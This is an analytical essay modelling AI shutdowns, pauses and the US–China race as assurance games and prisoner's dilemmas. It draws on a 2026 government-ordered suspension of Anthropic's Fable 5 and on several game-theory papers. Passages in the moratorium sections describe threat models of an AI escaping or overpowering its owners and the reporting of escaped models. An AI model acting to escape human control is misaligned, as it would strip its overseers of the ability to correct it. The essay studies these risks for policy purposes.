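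Many customers could also fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. After the suspension, the software vendor Cosmic told customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) that any workflows it had automatically moved to Opus 4.8 would stay there unless they switched them back. The fallback also helped Anthropic, because a customer who moves to Opus 4.8 still pays Anthropic.

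Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's action, and then rebounded, according to Hammond's (2026) Financial Times report, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, but the report gives no figure for June, so the size of the slowdown is unknown. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) puts second-quarter revenue above $11.5 billion, more than double the first quarter's. That total is a poor measure of the shutdown's effect because the shutdown covered only the last 18 days of the quarter.

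Some spending may have moved to OpenAI. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic "retook the lead from OpenAI" in card payments in July, so OpenAI must have been ahead in June. Slash doesn't say why. If customers did leave because of the shutdown, most seem to have returned quickly. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which draws on business spending data, 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points on June, while OpenAI's share rose by 0.23 points to 39.7%.

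Nobody has published a count of the customers who left because of the shutdown, or an estimate of what it cost the businesses that used Fable 5. Anthropic lists the episode as a risk in its share prospectus and warns of reputational harm, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports no loss figure. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected that some foreign customers might drift towards home-grown models, but Ramp's figures cover American businesses and could not show such a shift.

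The best evidence that d was small is that customers bought little of Fable 5 once it was available again. Ramp found that in the month after its return, the model made up only 6% of the tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) that businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of their spending on its models. Analysts and investors told Hammond that this was mainly because Fable 5 was expensive and older models could handle most business work. The shutdown itself may also have put some buyers off, as may the new classifier, which blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. Still, if most customers can easily do without a model, switching it off does them little harm.

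### Systems that people had relied on for longer

Dependence caused more disruption in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been available for more than a year. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who missed a familiar persona and others whose workflows broke without warning. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

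OpenAI had offered these people a newer and generally more capable model, and many still wanted the old one. Dependence therefore comes partly from habit and from work built around a system's quirks, so a better replacement doesn't remove it. We can't infer the size of d from the reversal, because some users threatened to leave, and customers lost to a rival belong in c. A cost belongs in d only if the operator would bear it even with every rival's system also off.

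Government use of Claude is a less direct comparison because the customer ended the relationship. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, after a dispute over military contract terms. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it may suffer "material revenue losses" from these events, while for the June shutdown it stresses damage to its reputation. Losing an established customer indefinitely probably costs more than losing a new product for nineteen days, but the two cases differ in both the length of the relationship and the length of the interruption, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

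### Adding dependence to the model

The original table left out the dependence cost. With d included, the payoffs to one side become:

| Own choice | Rival stops | Rival runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | −d | −c − x − d |
| Run | g − h | −h − x |

Running is now better than stopping when h is below g + d if the rival stops, or below c + d if the rival runs. Both thresholds have risen by d, so a dependence cost of 2 has the same effect on a side's choice as making the system 2 less harmful.

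Take the assurance game from before, with g = 4, c = 6, h = 5 and x = 0. With d = 0, each side stops if it is at least 50% confident that the other will. A dependence cost of only 0.5 raises the required confidence to 75%, because the formula becomes (c + d − h) / (c − g). At d = 1 a side would have to be certain, and above that even certainty isn't enough. With d = 2 the payoffs are these:

| g = 4, c = 6, h = 5, d = 2 | B stops | B runs |
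|---|---|---|
| A stops | −2, −2 | −8, −1 |
| A runs | −1, −8 | −5, −5 |

Running is dominant, although both sides would prefer the −2 they get if both stop to the −5 they get if both run, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. To make stopping dominant, an enforcer would need a penalty for running above 3, compared with 1 before anyone depended on the systems.

With d = 6, a joint shutdown gives each side −6 and joint running gives −5. Both sides now prefer joint running, and a treaty that forced them to switch off would leave each worse off by its own reckoning. This result depends on x, the harm that each system does to the other side. A joint shutdown is worthwhile only if d is less than h + x, so raising x from 0 to 2 would bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

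Only the part of d that falls on the decision-maker matters. The White House shut down a product used by British hospitals and Indian companies, but the US government did not bear their losses. A government may therefore order a shutdown that the operator would never choose. But a government that relies on a system for its own work may protect it from a regulator who wants it off.

### Dependence when every system goes off at once

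In June 2026 customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which were still running. A joint shutdown of all comparable systems would remove those alternatives, so d could be much larger when both sides stop than when only one does. The Fable 5 case therefore probably understates the cost of a joint shutdown.

The difference can turn the game into chicken. Suppose h = 7, with g = 4 and c = 6 as before, so that stopping would be dominant if nobody depended on the systems. Suppose also that each operator counts its users' losses as its own, and that these are 0 if users can turn to the rival's system and 4 if both systems are off. The payoffs to each side are then −4 if both stop, −6 for stopping alone, −3 for running alone and −7 if both run. Each operator should therefore stop if its rival stays on to serve the users, and run if its rival stops.

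This is less likely between hostile states, since a government that fears its rival's AI would be unlikely to let its hospitals turn to that AI for help. It is more likely between firms in the same country, and perhaps between allied countries that buy from the same few suppliers.

### Why pausing is cheaper and waiting is dearer

A pause in development carries little of this cost, because people keep the systems they already use. When OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September 2026, ChatGPT went on working. The company may disappoint investors or customers who were waiting for the next model, but nobody has to rebuild a workflow. If g, c and h were the same for both decisions, two rivals could be in an assurance game over a pause and in a prisoner's dilemma over switching off. Trust alone could sustain the pause, but they would need an enforcer to shut down their existing systems.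 A finding that a pause is self-enforcing is therefore weak evidence about a shutdown unless d is small. However, a pause leaves the risk from existing systems in place.

A pause doesn't stop dependence from growing. People continue to build existing systems into their work, and the staff who knew how to manage without them leave or forget. If d starts at zero and rises by 1 a year in the example with h = 5 and x = 0, the rivals are in an assurance game for the first year and a prisoner's dilemma for the next four. After that, both prefer to keep their systems running, even though the harm has not changed.

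Switching off a system is therefore least disruptive soon after its release, when there has been least time to find out whether it is dangerous. Officials had Amazon's warning about Fable 5 within two days. If a fault took two years to appear, d would be much higher by then, and a shutdown would require correspondingly stronger evidence of harm. This applies more to AI systems as a group than to any single model, since newer models often make older ones dispensable. By late August businesses were already spending more on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in late July, than on Fable 5. An operator may be able to wait for a successor if a fault is confined to one model, but if every current model shares the fault, d covers everything people have come to do with AI.

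### How backups lower the cost

After the shutdown, advisers told companies to prepare for another. Gartner recommended designing software that does not depend on a particular model, and a lawyer quoted by Bracy advised companies to include the loss of an AI model in their continuity plans. An Indian executive in *90 Minutes To Shutdown* suggested keeping contracts with several suppliers and using software that can switch between them. A phase-out period also helps by giving users time to make these preparations.

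Backups of this kind do more to protect users than to encourage operators to stop. A customer who can move to a rival's model in minutes suffers less when a system is switched off, so d falls. But an operator who stops alone then loses customers faster, and the one who keeps running gains them faster, so c and g rise. If d falls from 2 to 0 while g and c each rise by 2, the thresholds do not change. The operators still face a prisoner's dilemma, although they would now lose nothing from a joint shutdown. In practice, g and c may rise by less than d falls, which would make stopping easier.

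A rival's model is also useless as a backup if the rival switches it off at the same time or if it has the same fault. The useful backups in a joint shutdown are older systems known to be free of the fault, ordinary software, and staff who can still do the work themselves. These lower d without sending customers to a competitor. They are expensive to maintain while the AI system works, and a firm that pays for them may be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.

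## RAND's models of the US–China race as a prisoner's dilemma

The US government could order Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, but nobody can give such an order to both the United States and China. Two studies from RAND, where the prisoner's dilemma originated, use that game as a starting point for modeling the rivalry between the two states. Both studies are about the race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thought in most economic and military work. Neither covers switching off a system that is already running, so their results need some adapting to apply to a shutdown.

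### A choice between careful and fast development

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries that choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk, so even the careful option is milder than a pause. Exactly one country will develop AGI and get W, while the other gets a smaller payoff, L. (The letters here differ from RAND's, which would clash with c and x.) If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to q. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, K, which stands for disasters such as loss of control or a war between great powers.

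| Own pace | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | (W + L)/2 | qW + (1 − q)L − K |
| Fast | (1 − q)W + qL − K | (W + L)/2 − K |

If the rival is fast, a country suffers the shared harm K whatever it does, so it should go fast too and gain (½ − q)(W − L) in expected winnings. If the rival is careful, going fast brings the same gain but also causes K. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this gain is larger than K, and an assurance game when it is smaller.

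Suppose W is 20, L is 0 and q is 25%, so going fast is worth 5. If K is 3, a country gets 12 by going fast alone and 10 if both are careful, so both go fast and get 7 each. If K is 8, a country gets only 7 by going fast alone, and it prefers to be careful if it is at least 62.5% confident that the other will be.

The report's title therefore describes only one of its two results. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate W, L, q or K, so we can't tell from their model which game the United States and China are in. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, which would require a large K in Abraham and colleagues' model.

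K may not have to be very large. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two states that each value winning the race about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and would each have a 75% chance of winning if they broke an agreement first. It concludes that a perceived 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in the agreement. A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. If defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times as much as the present balance before allowing for catastrophe, and an 11% chance of catastrophe makes it worth no more than keeping the agreement. For a state that valued winning three times as much as the present balance, the perceived chance of catastrophe would have to be about 56%.

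The RAND model also assumes that both countries see the same risk. If one believes K is 8 and the other believes it is 3, the second will go fast whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will go fast too. Persuading only one government of the danger then doesn't help.

Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI. In their model it would require a negative K, meaning that reckless development benefited everyone, because they assume that one fast country is enough to cause the full shared cost. They mention, as a possible extension, that the risk might be higher if both accelerate. Suppose the cost is 3 if one country goes fast and 10 if both do, with the other numbers unchanged. A country then gets 12 by going fast and 10 by being careful if its rival is careful, but 0 by going fast and 2 by being careful if its rival goes fast. These payoffs make the game chicken,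 and they are no less plausible than any other case where the danger mostly requires two systems.

### Sabotage and the value of being ahead

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. (The proposal to deter a rival by threatening sabotage is a different game, closer to chicken.) Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes competition fiercer and less stable. Cooperation to stop AGI from spreading becomes possible when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

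States might choose sabotage over growth because they care about being ahead. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express this as a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. ψ measures rivalry, from zero, where a state ignores its rival's capability, to one, where it cares only about the gap. They assume that safety work slows the growth of capability, so a state that pauses to make its AI safer loses relative security if its rival races on. They conclude that both states will cut safety to the lowest workable level, because defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI is a later one.

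The formula has no term for harm from a state's own AI, and more capability always raises the score, so both states would race even if ψ were zero. Suppose we add a term for that harm, and running a system gives a state 4 points of capability but does it 2 points of damage. Running is then better by 2 points, whatever the rival does and whatever ψ is. If both states run their systems, each scores 2 − 4ψ, which is worse than the 0 from a joint shutdown only if ψ is above one half. If the damage rises to 5, stopping is always better. The formula therefore supports the narrower conclusion that rivalry can make a race leave both states worse off when it would otherwise benefit them, but they cut safety in this model because they treat the harm as small or distant.

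With sabotage, ψ does affect the choice, because sabotage acts directly on the rival. In an invented example, two cooperating states grow by 5% each and two saboteurs by 2% each, while a lone saboteur grows by 4% and its victim not at all. States that care only about their own growth (ψ = 0) are in an assurance game, because sabotaging a cooperator lowers a state's growth from 5% to 4%. Once ψ exceeds 0.2, sabotage is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At ψ = 1, each side scores zero whether both cooperate or both sabotage, so they gain nothing from a treaty. Great powers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma only if they care about their relative position, but not exclusively.

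### Enforcement without a court

A firm that breaks a shutdown order can expect a fine from its own government, but a state that breaks an agreement with another state mostly has to fear that state's response. The prospect of a response deters cheating only if the other state would find out in time, could impose a loss larger than the cheater's gain, and would rather respond than do nothing.

The simplest response is to switch one's own system back on. In a single round this threat is useless, because both sides have already chosen. Suppose instead that the game repeats, and each side keeps its system off as long as both have done so, but runs it forever once either has run. Game theorists call this policy grim trigger. Let δ be the chance that another round follows the present one. A side that cheats gains g − h in the current round, compared with the zero it would get from a joint shutdown.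 From then on both systems run, and it loses h + x in each round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cheating doesn't pay if

g − h ≤ (h + x) × δ/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (g − h)/(g + x).

With g = 4, c = 6, h = 2 and x = 0, the chance of another round must be at least 2/4, or 50%, to deter cheating. A cheater gains 2 now and loses an expected 6 later if the chance is 75%, but only about 0.7 if it is 25%, so it cheats in the second case. If a side also cares less about later rounds than about the present one, this lowers δ just as a smaller chance of another round would.

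The threat is believable in this example because c is larger than h, which means that once its rival is running, a side does better by running too. If h were larger than c, that side would prefer to leave its system off, and a rival who knew this could ignore the threat.

The harm to the rival, x, didn't affect either side's choice in the one-shot game, but it supports restraint in the repeated game, because a side that cheats brings its rival's damaging system back into use. If x is 6, the chance of another round need only be 20% for restraint to hold. Retaliation therefore deters best for weapon-like systems, which have a small h and a large x, provided the rivalry continues.

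The loss from stopping alone, c, does not appear in the condition, but it matters to a side that is unsure what its rival will do. If the rival never intended to stop, the side that stopped loses an extra c − h = 4 in the first round, before it can react. We can therefore treat the repeated game as an assurance game between grim trigger and always running, and calculate the required confidence:

| Chance of another round | Required confidence that the rival will also follow grim trigger |
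|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 20% |

When the game is repeated, the players therefore need less enforcement but have to trust each other more. Researchers have found the same in laboratory experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Martinez Martinez and Normann explain that uncertainty about what the other player will do is a key factor in cooperation.

Permanent retaliation is also a harsh response to what may be a false alarm. At δ = 75%, two rounds of retaliation followed by a return to joint shutdown would reduce a cheater's expected payoff by 2.6, which is enough to deter cheating for a gain of 2. One round would reduce it by only 1.5, which is too little. Two rivals who expect to misread each other sometimes would do better with the two-round rule than with permanent retaliation.

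Abraham and colleagues adapt grim trigger to a race that ends when AGI arrives. Until then, each country collects interim returns from its AI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the threat of retaliation can sustain joint caution as long as interim returns are higher when both countries are cautious than when both race. If AGI could arrive soon, the size of the winner's advantage and how much a burst of speed improves the odds of winning also matter. Repetition does not always help, since in Root's result it adds to the pressure to compete. A lead gained in one round may carry over to the next, which gives each side a reason to seek one early.

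### Treaties, penalties and side payments

Retaliation does not change the payoffs of each round. A treaty can, but signing one changes them on its own only if governments mind breaking their word. A large enough penalty for running would again make stopping the dominant strategy. Catalini and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance as well as liability law for firms, but a penalty between states would need someone to collect it.

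Deposits are one way round this. Suppose each state places 5 with a neutral third party, which hands a state's deposit to its rival if that state runs its system:

| g = 4, c = 6, h = 2, deposit 5 | B stops | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −1, −3 |
| A runs | −3, −1 | −2, −2 |

Stopping is now dominant, and if both states stop, both get their money back. A side payment, in which each state promises the other 5 for stopping, produces the same table, but it relies on a state paying after it has run its system and gained an advantage. The deposit avoids that problem because the state has already handed over the money. The third party must still be able to tell who is running a system, and a state that expects to dominate the world may not care about losing any deposit it could afford.

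Sharing the winnings works differently, because it reduces the advantage of winning the race. In the RAND example with K = 3, the first country to reach AGI gets 20 and the other gets nothing. If a treaty makes the winner hand over more than 4, the gap between their payoffs falls below 12, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The countries would then have to trust each other to be careful and to share afterwards.

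Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, the brakes have to restrain both sides. Inspection helps show whether the brakes are on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect verification and enforcement to make cooperation more likely, but note that inspectors may learn secrets. According to the work on hardware guarantees, states could also leave an agreement suddenly if it relied on verification alone. Controls built into the chips could make running alone slower and less rewarding, which would lower g.

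### When there may be no next round

Retaliation fails as a deterrent if the first successful cheat settles the contest. In the earlier example with δ = 75%, a cheater gains 2 and then expects to lose 6. If cheating also has more than about a 15% chance of producing a decisive lead worth 20, after which the rival can no longer respond, cheating is worthwhile. A catastrophe would also remove the next round, which weakens the threat of retaliation, but it would hurt the cheater too, which gives each side a separate reason to stop. Neither retaliation nor catastrophe will deter a government that gives little weight to the catastrophe and believes it can gain a decisive lead.

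Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models pausing development as a prisoner's dilemma with a time limit on retaliation. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time, but if the rival does respond in time, both return to racing and get 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. At that modest threshold, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success.

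The response has to come faster as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, the lagging country would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader, but after two years of pause it would need less than six. Inspection must therefore become more intensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, and halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to almost 32 months. But the direction of the effect seems right for any pause during which computing power keeps growing.

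### Systems that can come back on

A state that secretly restarts an existing AI system doesn't need to develop anything, so it can begin to benefit within hours or days if the chips and staff are still in place. This makes cheating on a shutdown easier than cheating on a pause. But the rival can restart just as fast, so the time before it retaliates depends mostly on how long it takes to notice.

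A round lasts as long as it takes to detect cheating and respond. Suppose there is an even chance each year that the rivalry ends, through a catastrophe or a decisive lead. If detection and response take a year, δ is 50%, which is barely enough to sustain the shutdown in the example. If they take a month, δ is about 94%, and a side needs only about 11% initial confidence in its rival. If they take two years, δ is 25% and the shutdown collapses.

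Experiments support the value of a fast response. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of people play 60-second prisoner's dilemmas in which they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. In most versions the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. It was less than half that when players could change their choice only eight times, and close to zero when they chose once. The high rate is striking because each game had a fixed end, and in theory players who know which round is the last will defect in it, then in the round before, and so on back to the start. However, the players could see at once what their partner was doing, and no single moment of defection could win the game outright.

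Rival states would have neither assurance. A company can't secretly sell a chatbot to millions of people, but a state could run a military or research system inside a closed data centre. Retaliation is therefore likely to work better for public products than for the systems that most worry military planners.

Dependence also weakens the threat, because joint running restores something people miss. If each side loses d from dependence in every round its system is off, the condition becomes δ ≥ (g + d − h)/(g + x). In the example, a d of 1 raises the required chance of another round from 50% to 75%. At d = 2, cheating is worthwhile even if the game is certain to continue, because joint running is no worse than joint shutdown. Abraham and colleagues require that joint caution yield more than joint acceleration in the meantime. For a shutdown, this means that d must be smaller than h + x. A pause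 meets this requirement more easily because its d is small.

Each side must keep its system ready to run so that it can retaliate quickly, but this also makes it easy to cheat. Deleting the model or dismantling the data centre would slow a cheater down, but a side that did this alone would lose its means of retaliation. If both did so, neither could restart quickly and there would be less need for retaliation, but each would have to be sure that the other had not kept a copy.

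## Two models of a moratorium between states as an assurance game

RAND's model of a race between two states is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm from haste is small and an assurance game if it is large. Abraham and colleagues did not estimate that harm. Two other papers argue that it is large enough, at least for superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task), and conclude that a moratorium on developing superintelligence could serve each state's own interest. Some of the reasons for such a pause in development no longer apply once a system is in use.

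### Why winning the race may be as bad as losing it

Those who want the United States to race believe that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both beliefs and argues that anyone who holds them should expect the race to be extremely dangerous, even for the state most likely to win.

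The race could lead to war before anyone gains a decisive advantage. A military advantage is decisive only if it defeats nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival that expected the leader to gain one would have reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories first. The rival might hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, but then the leader would have nobody to race against. It might also hold back if it didn't know how far the project had got, but a project of that size is hard to hide. Or it might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work.

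A state that avoids war could still lose control of its own system, because a system that can overpower any army can also overpower its owner's. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that the pursuit of a decisive advantage makes it more likely. The system's abilities would have to improve very quickly to stay ahead of every rival's, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.

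Even a controlled superintelligence would give a company, a project leader or a security agency overwhelming power over everyone else in the country. An American project meant to protect liberal democracy could therefore end it. This danger may not deter the decision-makers, since they might expect to hold that power themselves.

A state must get past all three dangers to benefit from winning. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each, it would have only about a 50% chance of getting past all three. The argument doesn't apply to a government that only wants a general lead in technology, but Katzke and Futerman point out that such a government doesn't need to race to superintelligence.

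### How much trust the moratorium needs

If the dangers are this great, neither state wants to build superintelligence unless it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman therefore model the race as an assurance game, with its two equilibria. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (Read in the usual order, their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back dominant and contradict their text.)

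The required confidence is then 1/9, or about 11%, so even unreliable verification could be good enough. But another of their examples implies a much higher figure. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, holding back is riskier than building, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% confident that China would too.

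This second example leaves out war and concentrated power. If the American project also had a 15% chance of provoking a ruinous war, the total chance of ruin from building would be 23.5%. The United States would then need only 76.5% confidence in China, less than the 80% it already has. So how good verification must be depends on risks that Katzke and Futerman don't estimate.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

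In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost of a catastrophe at which pausing becomes the better choice. Each of two states either races or pauses, and there are three possible outcomes for each:

- A safe win, in which the state gets superintelligence first and keeps it under control, is worth 1.
- A safe loss, in which the rival wins and keeps control, is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if the loser shares some of the benefits.
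- A catastrophe, in which the winner loses control, is worth −K to both states. (Roussel and colleagues write C.)

A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing the catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a quantity called σ (sigma). One of the two states always wins in their formulas, so σ works more like the role of luck in the race than like uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, which is how they describe it. They leave uncertainty about who is ahead to future work, but expect it to make a moratorium easier to sustain.

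With σ = 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5. In an even race, this raises its chance from 50% to 81.8%. Suppose the winner takes everything. If both states pause, each gets 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses gets

0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15K),

which is no better than 0.5 once K reaches 1.59. From there on, each state prefers to pause if its rival pauses.

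If the rival races, a state that also races gets 0.425 − 0.15K. A state that pauses gets 0.182 − 0.818 × 0.15K, because it still has an 18.2% chance of winning safely. Pausing is the better of the two only once K reaches 8.86. Between 1.59 and 8.86 the states are therefore in an assurance game. At K = 5, for example, the payoffs to one side are these:

| Even race, K = 5 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
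|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each state should pause if it is at least 20% confident that the other will. At K = 2 the required confidence is 79%.

Both thresholds fall if winning matters less. If the loser still gets 0.3, they fall to 0.81 and 5.91. They also fall if luck plays a larger part, because racing then improves a state's chances of winning by less. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16.

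The states face a different game when one of them has a clear lead. The table compares an even race with one in which the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, again with σ = 0.1 and the winner taking everything.

| What the states do | Even race | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | K below 1.59 | K below 1.35 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | K from 1.59 to 8.86 | Never |
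| Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | K from 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Both pause without needing trust | K above 8.86 | K above 3.56 |

Roussel and colleagues call the case in which only the laggard races "Subversion". The leader can pause and still win 62% of the time. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. By their formulas, there is no assurance game once the leader's chance of winning exceeds about 79%.

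An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, whereas Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to race is greatest when the states are nearly level. The formulas give some support to both. In an even race, a joint pause becomes an equilibrium at a lower K, but the two states have to trust each other to reach it. With a clear leader, the laggard agrees to pause only if the catastrophe would be worse, but the pause then needs no trust.

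### When stopping means switching off

A state that pauses in this model stays in the contest. Even if both pause, one of them eventually wins, so the "moratorium" is closer to slow and safe development than to a lasting ban. A state that switched off its system while its rival kept running would probably have less than an 18% chance of coming out ahead.

Suppose instead that a state that stops alone cannot win, and that a joint shutdown is still worth 0.5 to each. If the rival runs, stopping yields −0.15K and running yields 0.425 − 0.15K. Running is better for any K, because the rival's system creates the same 15% risk either way. A state therefore never stops first out of fear of catastrophe alone. If the rival stops, stopping is better when K exceeds 2.33, so the game is an assurance game for every K above that value. At K = 5, the confidence a state needs that its rival will stop rises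 from 20% to 52%.

Neither paper includes the dependence cost, d, which is reasonable for a system that doesn't exist yet. In the shutdown version with K = 5, a d above 0.4 would make running alone better than a joint shutdown and turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

A shutdown of AI systems already in wide use would also be harder to verify. Drawing on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Katzke and Futerman argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology is not integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Otherwise, inspectors need so much access that they learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. A superintelligence project meets these conditions while still under development, since it needs enormous data centres and nobody yet relies on the result. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in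 general is unlikely to succeed, because people use the same systems for civilian and military work. A shutdown would face the same problem.

### Doubt, defeat and distrust

Political leaders may think the danger is smaller than these models require. If a government in the even race put the risk from racing at 5% rather than 15%, and expected the same gain in speed, it would join a pause only if K reached about 6.8, rather than 1.59. Roussel and colleagues reply that concern is growing. They cite the more than 30,000 signatures on the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded. But this is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, and founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

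Katzke and Futerman instead answer that a government seeking a decisive weapon must already believe the system would be powerful enough to destroy the government itself. It would therefore have to accept that losing control would be disastrous, but a confident government could still think this very unlikely.

Another objection is that a state may consider domination by its rival as bad as a catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this means K = 0 if the winner takes everything. An even race is then a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but gets only 0.425 if both race and 0.5 if both pause. Katzke and Futerman make the same assumption about domination in their example of the United States and China. They reply that cooperation doesn't require a state to put humanity's survival above its own. An agreement could work by making the rival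 less likely to build. In their example, it would have to cut the chance that the rival builds from 20% to below 10%. The moratorium would then depend more on inspection than on a shared fear of catastrophe.

Even if both governments see the danger and want the moratorium, they may race because each expects the other to. In the example with K = 5, each would get −0.33 instead of 0.5. Katzke and Futerman hope that two states that recognise each other as rational will see that neither has a reason to cheat. But in their illustration, a state that intends to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival races too, so it gains by promising restraint. As Aumann argued, such a promise is therefore weak evidence that the state will hold back. Visible steps that require a sacrifice would be better evidence.

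Some critics of the prisoner's dilemma object mainly to its simplicity, rather than its payoffs. States act more than once, have different information, and might face a superintelligence that acts as a third player with its own aims. Repeated play can sustain a moratorium, but secret information can work against one by making each side suspect the other of cheating.

### The case for restraint in public debate

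Martin and Kelly recommend that the United States and China both show restraint. In an assurance game, restraint is rational for each state only if it expects the other to show restraint too. Wagman states this condition explicitly.

Martin and Kelly's sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on the development and deployment of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Deployment includes systems already in use, so this proposal is closer to a shutdown than either formal model.

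An essay in Fortune (2026) also compares AI competition to a stag hunt, but the shared benefit is more modest. Part of it is preventing mistakes, such as overestimating each other's threat or using AI recklessly in a conflict. The two countries could work towards that without switching off their systems.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have so far chosen something like this modest goal. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super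 intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for reporting.

Some ideas for the next round, due in November, went further. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 proposed that the two sides agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly each must report an escaped model, and what happens if either fails to report in time.

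On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the speech, Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

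Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control at all times, as Xiong (2026) reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

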